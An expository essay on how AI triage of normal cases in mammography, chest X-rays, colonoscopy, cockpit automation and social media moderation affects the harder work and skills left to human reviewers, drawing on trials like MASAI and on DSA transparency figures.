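The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's procedure. The AI gave each scan in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout. If a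 scan scored 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first reading it unmarked.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that only 7.2% of the scans scored 10. Readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women (772 with AI and 765 without).

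In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

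Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Based on the rates, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial also made the radiologists' mix of work harder. Two radiologists still read each of the riskiest scans, while most other scans got one reading instead of two, so the riskiest scans rose from about 7% of ordinary readings to about 13%. The number of consensus meetings barely changed, so with fewer readings overall, radiologists held 3.3 meetings for every 100 readings instead of 1.8. They referred 3.8% of women's scans for discussion with AI and 3.7% without it, although Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists would feel anxious about reading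 alone and refer more.

Screening improved despite this harder mix, which is reassuring but does not show that the mix was harmless. The AI also gave radiologists risk scores and marks on the images. If that help raised their accuracy while the harder mix lowered it, the trial would have measured only the combined effect. The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so a 44% cut in readings may not mean a 44% cut in hours.

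Before each session, the radiologists in the trial rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the control group. The comparison was fairer because the same 16 people read for both groups, but this also kept them practising ordinary double reading. The trial therefore could not show what happens to radiologists who work only on a reduced list, and it provides little evidence about the loss of skill that researchers have studied among doctors using AI in colonoscopy.

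### Why people miss rare targets

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the risk scores partly because they expected the scores to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans, where cancer is very rare, and missed cancers on high-risk ones. They based this expectation on research into the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect in a laboratory search task in 2005. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A target in this kind of search stays in view until the person moves on, unlike the brief jumps of the clock hand in Mackworth's vigilance experiment, so people can miss rare targets even when they have as much time as they want.

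Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts in a real clinic do the same. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough to leave the overall prevalence almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they missed as many as 30% during routine work.

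Because the cancers were the same, a difference in the images cannot explain the result. This comparison is close to the one needed to test whether the remaining work is harder, and it suggests that removing normal scans could make radiologists better at finding disease. But the special session also differed from clinical work in that no patient depended on it, and the radiologists may have concentrated harder because they knew they were in a study.

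Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the reason affects what removing normal scans would achieve. If people become reluctant to report anything, a list with a higher proportion of cancers should lead them to report more cancers but also more false alarms. If their attention drifts, such a list might help them find more cancers without raising more false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most of the misses at low prevalence to drifting attention.

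The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It gave them occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that trained radiologists are susceptible to it.

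How many normal scans AI removes also matters. The laboratory studies compared prevalences as far apart as 1% and 50%, but removing the tagged scans in PRAIM would raise the prevalence of detected cancer only from 0.6% to 1.6%. A larger cut in MASAI, removing all scans with scores of 1 to 7, would have raised it from 0.6% to 2.6%. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, those scans made up 76% of the AI group's total but accounted for only six of its 244 cancers. Cancer would still be rare in the remaining scans, so radiologists would probably gain much less than the laboratory figures suggest.

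### A list that is half cancer

In a Swedish experiment, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*) used a far more extreme list of 758 old mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The researchers compared the results with other radiologists' decisions on the same scans during routine screening between 2010 and 2013.

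| | Routine screening | Half-cancer list, no AI | Half-cancer list, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans flagged by either reader | 34% | 59% | 46% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| Specificity | 96% | 67% | 85% |

When radiologists worked without AI on the list where half the scans showed cancer, they flagged 77 more cancers than the original readers had, and 109 more healthy women. Nobody had told them the proportion of cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually noticed how common cancer was and, without realizing it, became more willing to flag a scan. The annotators in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* shifted in the same direction.

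A greater readiness to flag scans does not seem to explain the whole change. Psychologists separate willingness to say yes from the ability to tell two kinds of image apart, which they often measure with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. d′ fell from about 2.0 in routine screening to 1.4 on the list where half the cases were cancer. If radiologists had only become more willing to flag scans, sensitivity would have risen and specificity would have fallen, but d′ would have stayed the same. By this rough measure, the radiologists in the experiment were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, even though they found more cancers.

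Several features of the design other than the high prevalence could also explain the results. The original readers were different people, and they could see each woman's earlier images, biopsy history and reported symptoms, which the radiologists in the experiment could not. A harmless feature that looks the same on an earlier scan is easy to dismiss, so the lack of earlier images may have caused many of the false alarms. The radiologists in the experiment also knew that their decisions would not send any healthy woman for further tests. The comparison also favours the original readers because their recalls helped determine which women received a cancer diagnosis within two years.

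The experiment by Evans and colleagues is better evidence that higher prevalence helps people find cancer, because it compared the same cancers under both conditions within one research programme. On the list where half the cases were cancer, sensitivity rose but specificity fell. If both changed by the same amount on the list left in PRAIM after removing the scans AI classed as normal, which would have 16 cancers per 1,000 scans, radiologists would flag about three more cancers and 280 more healthy women for every 1,000 scans. A change that large is unlikely when prevalence rises only to 1.6%, but even a modest loss of specificity could outweigh the benefit when nearly everyone is healthy.

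Showing the radiologists an AI's assessment brought their specificity most of the way back to its routine level. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so it flagged only 36% of the scans, and the radiologists moved towards its judgement. But after consensus discussion, the radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. A hospital that removes normal scans would therefore need to consider whether an AI threshold set for ordinary screening still suits the remaining scans.

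### How much radiologist time is at stake

Extra false alarms matter for workload too, because discussing a scan takes much longer than reading it. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates how much time Norway could save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each scan. Reading time would halve, from 6.5 to 3.3 person-years a year across the country. But reading takes up only 9% of the work of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, who also examine recalled women and patients with symptoms, so their total workload would fall by only about 4.5%.

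Even that estimate may be too high, because Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute per reading, whereas the measured mean was 41 seconds. At 41 seconds, the saving would be about 2.2 person-years.

A rise in recalls could cancel out the time saved. Each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, and radiologists in Norway recalled 3.2% of women in 2024. By the study's figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate reached about 4.8%. Recalls did not rise by nearly that much in PRAIM or MASAI, and the PRAIM calculation suggests that removing normal scans would reduce them.

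The Norwegian timings also suggest how much time extra false alarms might take once the normal scans are removed. For every 100 scans in PRAIM's AI group, removing those tagged as normal would save about 119 minutes of reading, at one minute per reading, and 39 minutes of consensus discussion. If radiologists' readiness to flag the other 41 scans rose as much as it did in the half-cancer experiment, they would need about 12 extra discussions, which would take 146 of the 157 minutes saved. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a hospital should count discussions and recalls as well as readings.

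### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

AI has gone further in taking normal scans away from radiologists with chest X-rays than with mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort mammograms, but not to replace the radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) judged AI ready to sort out normal chest X-rays in practice without a radiologist reading them. It reviewed 11 studies, only two of which followed X-rays as they arrived. Vasilev was also the first author of the one large study under real working conditions.

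The share of films the AI could remove ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The table uses five of the studies to show how much such systems can differ. Its percentages of abnormal films are calculated from the counts in the review.

| Setting | Films | Removed as normal | Abnormal films among those removed | Share of all abnormal films missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 (0.08%) | 3.8% |
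| Several sites, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 (0.10%) | 33.3% |
| Preventive screening, Russia | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 (0.09%) | unclear |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 (0.71%) | 2.8% |
| Hospitals, the Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 (2.03%) | 8.0% |

An AI can miss a large share of the abnormal films even when very few of the films it removes are abnormal. In the Indian study, only one removed film in a thousand was abnormal, but those films made up a third of all the abnormal ones. Disease was so rare there that an AI could clear almost everything and still be right 99.9% of the time. A hospital would not discover such misses unless it audited a sample of the films that nobody reads.

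Vasilev and colleagues give a sensitivity of 99.9% for the large Russian study done under working conditions, but their counts appear to treat every film that the AI did not remove as a correctly identified abnormal one. That would make 45% of a general screening population abnormal, while their review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. The 290 abnormal films among the about 315,000 removed are more informative, but calculating the share of abnormal films that the AI missed would require knowing how many of the other films were abnormal.

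Vasilev and colleagues expect removing normal films to help radiologists, because long runs of them may lead radiologists to stop looking too soon. That fits the research on prevalence, but their review does not test it. The review reports accuracy, time and cost, but not how tired radiologists become, how many errors they make or what trainees learn when only the remaining films reach them. Radiologists in PRAIM and MASAI still read every scan, so none of these studies provides direct evidence on whether removing the normal scans makes the others harder to read.

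Trainees need to see normal films to learn what normal variation looks like, so the effect on them would probably depend on how many of these the AI removed. In the Emirati study, about 95% of the remaining films were normal, so trainees would have plenty of examples. In the Indian study, only four of the 2,026 remaining films were normal. A trainee who read only those 2,026 films would have almost no chance to learn when to leave a healthy patient alone. A qualified radiologist might come to distrust the long run of abnormal films, as participants in the galaxy experiment seemed to distrust long runs of identical answers.

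## Colonoscopy and flying when skills are used less

Bainbridge predicted that unused skills would fade. The breast screening studies could not test this, but researchers have looked for the effect in doctors who use AI during colonoscopies and in airline pilots who rely on automatic controls.

### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths known as polyps. The main targets are adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspected polyps on the video screen.

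Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a randomized trial, the software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

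An endoscopist performed every colonoscopy, and on AI days the software helped with all of them rather than taking over the easy ones. The study therefore bears on whether people lose skill, not on what happens when their cases get harder.

Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the fall. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and they still did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

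Two letters to the journal offered other explanations. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that endoscopists may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other tasks, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. They think endoscopists may start "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". If that habit carried over to days without AI, detection could fall within weeks even though endoscopists could still recognize an adenoma. Detection might also recover just as fast.

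### What else changed at the four centres

Staff changes are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers counted only endoscopists who worked in both periods. Changes in workload and patients are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other reasons for an examination. The number of these colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking, so they could not check whether people were hurrying.

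Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records of 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second, so the researchers could adjust for it only crudely.

The colonoscopies done with AI also suggest that the patients may have changed. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these procedures, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. A previous trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so the same endoscopists with similar patients should have reached about 34%. If patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be low both with and without AI, even if the endoscopists were as skilled as before.

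Budzyń and colleagues instead argued from the same figures that using AI weakens endoscopists' unaided work, so randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with weakened endoscopists. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because it had no group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using AI.

Chance may have contributed to the fall in detection. Detection dropped by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates, but by only about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for preventing cancer, did not change. In their reply to the letters, the researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating"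 and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies found no loss

One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

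| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the experienced group's confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The experienced endoscopists also did no better while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked or distrusted it, and people who never relied on a tool are unlikely to do much worse without it.

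Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that timing could explain the different results. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. So any harm might be temporary.

A Japanese study counts against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,712 matched patients over three years at one centre, where AI was installed in half the examination rooms. Endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, much as in Poland, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Those who had started with high rates improved.

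Endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called it reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that endoscopists found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers of cancers were small (31 and 16) and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. Such differences would also make the study's other comparisons less reliable.

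Doctors are more worried than these results justify. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a 2026 survey of US health-care workers feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish one.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

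Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so any loss of skill has had much longer to develop. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a flight simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The researchers took away two kinds of automation separately and counted errors large enough to matter on a real flight. The first kind included the autopilot, which moves the controls, and the flight director, which displays the movements a pilot should make. The second was the flight management computer, which navigates by following a route that the pilots enter before departure.

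| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| **Flying by hand, without autopilot or flight director** | |
| Keep to the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Keep to the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Keep to the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| **Navigating by radio beacon and chart, without the computer** | |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 (25%) |
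| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 (38%) |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots made no course errors, four speed errors and one altitude error on arrival. Their hand flying was a little worse, but the difference was not significant in this small sample. Casner and colleagues described their hand flying as rusty. The pilots did much worse at navigation, and only one completed the whole exercise without an error. Most could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

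The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before their years with automation or compare them with pilots who had kept navigating by hand. Forgetting is still a good explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in using beacons and none still practised. It explains the trouble with failed instruments less well, because three pilots had not had much training in handling such failures, and those who practised this in refresher courses did no better than the rest.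 Some pilots may never have learned to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

An older experiment gives firmer evidence of forgetting. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. Their control of the aircraft held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. The pattern matches the one in the simulator, although a complete break from flying is more drastic than flying every week with the automation on.

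### Where the freed attention goes

Van de Sande and colleagues hoped that people would make good use of the attention a machine saves them. Designers of cockpit automation hoped for the same, since one purpose of the automation is to give pilots more time to follow the flight's progress. To test this, Casner and colleagues asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director.

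Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation is doing rather than leaving it to run. With only 16 pilots, the correlations cannot rule out the simpler explanation that easily distracted people fly worse with or without years of automation.

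### Rules and practice for manual flying

US rules on how recently a pilot must have flown allow for the difference between physical and mental skills. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which demands more mental work. These limits deal with pilots who stop flying, but an airline pilot can fly every week and still hardly ever navigate without the computer.

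Many airlines let pilots switch off automation for practice. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two turned both off. Casner and colleagues doubted that following the flight director's guidance by hand was enough to maintain pilots' instrument skills. They recommended more practice without either aid, and more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosing faults, possibly on computer-based simulators.

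### Which skills are most at risk

The best-supported loss is in the ability to keep track of a changing situation and know what comes next, which both the 1971 experiment and the simulator study found. The evidence on physical control is less consistent. Casner and colleagues found it mostly intact, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. Colonoscopy adds little on this point. The Polish endoscopists reached the far end of the bowel in about 99% of colonoscopies in both periods, but the software had never guided the camera for them, so they had plenty of practice at it.

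Of these skills, searching an image is the closest to the work of a radiologist or content moderator, but the evidence that it fades is the weakest. That evidence is the Polish result, which has other plausible explanations and was not reproduced in the Norwegian and Japanese studies. People who review separate cases also have less need for the skill that pilots most clearly lost.

### Skills that people never learn

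All the pilots in the simulator study had learned to fly by hand before automation took over most of the work. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result for hand flying might not hold if airlines trained new pilots differently. Most of the colonoscopy evidence has the same limit, because the Polish endoscopists were all veterans and the Japanese study left out novices.

The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway come closer to trainees, although each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. AI raised their detection rate by almost eight points while it was on. After it was removed, their rate was still more than four points above its starting level, but almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and endoscopists, which suggests that AI didn't teach them much. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies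 in the last phase, so the result depends mainly on the other four. The group was also gaining ordinary experience over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI from the start and some without, over 6,000 later patients. Those trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the camera, which is when endoscopists do most of their looking. People who worry that AI harms trainees would expect the opposite. But the study included only six endoscopists and didn't assign their training at random, so the AI-trained group may simply have been more careful people. The result is also weak evidence about how well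 they would cope if they lost the AI.

A skill that trainees never learn matters only if they will need it. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said that within 15 to 20 years the technology had improved enough for them to handle many complications without doing so. His example is encouraging only if the machine eventually handles the emergencies too. If an AI passes its hardest cases to people, some people must still be able to decide them, including those who started work after it had taken the easy ones.

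## Content moderation when reviewers see mainly escalated posts

Large social media platforms have gone further than hospitals in letting AI decide cases alone. Radiologists in the German and Swedish screening studies still read every scan, but most posts that Facebook and TikTok remove come down without human review. Human moderators see posts that software passes on, posts that users report and decisions that users dispute. These may not be the hardest posts to judge, because platforms also choose posts for review based on how harmful they might be and how fast they are spreading.

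### From upload to appeal

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires large platforms to regularly publish figures on their moderation in the EU. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) also describes the steps a post can go through.

Meta's software first compares a new post with images, videos, texts and links that the company has already banned, and usually removes any copy. A classifier, an AI model that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule, also works on material that nobody has seen before. Depending on the result, the software leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a reviewer. Reviewers often specialize in a subject or region, and they can ask specialist staff for guidance on complex cases. The author of a removed post can appeal, and so can someone who reported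 a post that Meta left up.

Many posts never reach a human reviewer. In May 2026, for example, TikTok removed a post for harassment and bullying, using automated measures both to detect the violation and to make the decision, according to the post's entry in the DSA Transparency Database (*Statement of reason details*, 2026). *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million such entries from eight large platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

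Other posts go to people no matter how easy they are. Meta's staff review every notice in which a user claims a post is illegal, apart from duplicates. Facebook received about 654,000 of these notices in the first half of 2025, and only about a fifth led Meta to remove or restrict anything. So a large part of a moderator's job is deciding that a post can stay.

### Ambiguous, disturbing or urgent

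The rule that orders an escalation queue determines which kinds of hard cases reviewers get. Like the system in the wildlife experiment, platforms typically send people the cases with middling scores (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Reviewers then get ambiguous posts, such as a threat that may be a joke.

A queue ordered by severity gives reviewers disturbing posts, such as videos of suicide or terrorism, which can be horrible to watch but easy to judge. A queue ordered by reach gives them posts that are spreading quickly, so they have less time to decide and a mistake affects more people.

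Facebook ranks posts for review by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break a rule. All else equal, a post with a 90% chance of breaking a rule would rank above one with a 50% chance, even though the classifier's prediction is much less certain for the second. Facebook's reviewers may therefore see clearer cases than they would if the queue put the most uncertain posts first.

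### What software leaves for people to remove

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU, not counting advertisements and sales listings. Software removed 81% of them. The table, calculated from Meta's counts, shows how that share varied by type of violation.

| Rule broken | Removals | Removed automatically | Share of the removals that were not automatic | Appeals that succeeded |
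|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 1% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 4% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.4 million | 77% | 2% | 46% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.6 million | 71% | 10% | 39% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 11% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 26% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 14% | 16% |
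| All, including other rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 100% | 35% |

Automation has changed the mix of violations that people deal with. Spam made up almost half of all removals, but people removed hardly any of it. Bullying, hateful conduct and incitement made up 12% of all removals but half of those that people had to make. Whether a post breaks these rules often depends on who is speaking to whom and in what tone.

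Meta's figures cannot show whether moderators have become worse at judging the same posts. The figures leave out the posts that reviewers decided to keep, and Meta did not publish how long a reviewer spends on a post or how often two reviewers agree.

The number of removals is also a poor measure of moderators' workload. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about 6 million for the 3,738 moderators who cover the EU, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators must therefore spend most of their time on other work, such as reviewing posts they leave up and handling appeals.

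TikTok's removal totals are also hard to compare over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of its moderation figures, gave 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. TikTok reported about 112 million for the second half, but Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that this total included comments for the first time.

### Mistakes that come back as appeals

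TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct. If the other 2.4% were wrong, its software made about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. Someone checking those decisions at random would find about one mistake in every 42, and people are bad at monitoring for mistakes that rare.

More than a third of appeals against Facebook's removals succeeded, so a reviewer who handles appeals sees mistakes far more often than one who checks a random sample. Across all platforms, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) found that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions.

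Appeals show reviewers only the mistakes that someone disputes. Meta reported that it later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company estimated that about one in ten of its removals worldwide was wrong. The two figures cover different places, periods and kinds of action, but the gap suggests that many wrongly removed posts are never restored. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not comply with the Digital Services Act. If users find it hard to appeal, reviewers will see fewer of the software's mistakes.

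Appeals may include some of the easier work left to people. More than half of the appeals over nudity succeeded, and software had made 94% of those removals. A person can probably see at once that a photograph of breastfeeding was wrongly removed. Only 12% of appeals over hateful conduct succeeded. People had made about half of those removals, and a second reviewer may have agreed with the first or been reluctant to overrule a colleague.

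Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals and forbids platforms to make them "solely on the basis of automated means". It does not specify how much a person must do. A platform might argue that it complies if a reviewer approves the software's recommendation on each appeal, but this would invite automation bias. Meta's median time for deciding an appeal was 0.9 hours, but that includes any wait in the queue, so it does not show how long anyone spent considering the appeal.

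Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). Its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, but their decisions are not binding. In the first half of 2025, such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Only users with a strong grievance are likely to go this far, so this figure is not the platforms' error rate on all hard cases. Appeals Centre Europe may also decide for the user by default if it does not receive the disputed content within 30 days (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

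### Reviewers for each language

Judging an insult or a threat usually takes someone who knows the language. Meta had far more reviewers for some EU languages than for others, and the share of its software's removals that were later reversed also varied by language.

| Language | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram | Automatic removals on Facebook later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
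| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| French | 606 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |

Each language's reversal rate is higher than the overall 4.1%, probably because the overall figure also covers other automated actions, such as closing fake accounts. The Spanish reviewers also serve countries outside Europe, and extra English and French teams handle reports from elsewhere. Meta has another 4,600 reviewers worldwide for nudity and other material that can be judged without knowing a particular language.

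A low reversal rate could mean that the software is accurate, but it could also mean that few users appeal or that nobody is available to recognize the mistakes. Meta has only one Maltese reviewer, so it cannot have another reconsider that person's decisions. Poland had 24.5 million monthly Facebook users and Germany 32.9 million, but Meta had nearly five times as many German reviewers as Polish ones. A surge of difficult posts would therefore be harder to handle in Polish than in German.

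### A routing threshold that follows the backlog

Suppose a team can review 1,000 posts an hour and usually receives 900 at its current routing threshold. A news event then raises the number to 1,500 an hour for four hours. By the end, 2,000 posts are waiting, so a new one waits two hours if the team reviews posts in order. When the rate returns to normal, the team can clear only 100 extra posts an hour, so it needs 20 hours to catch up. A harmful post may have reached most of its audience before a reviewer sees it.

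Software errors can cause the same trouble. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives late in 2025. Reviewers are likely to face a wave of appeals after such a fault.

Lykouris and Weng modelled this problem. They noted that in mid-2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer. In their model, the AI can see what type of post has arrived and knows how harmful posts of that type tend to be. Only a reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is. Without a review, the AI chooses between keeping and removing the post, whichever has the lower expected loss. The benefit of a review is the loss it avoids:

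benefit of review = smaller expected loss × time people would spend viewing the post

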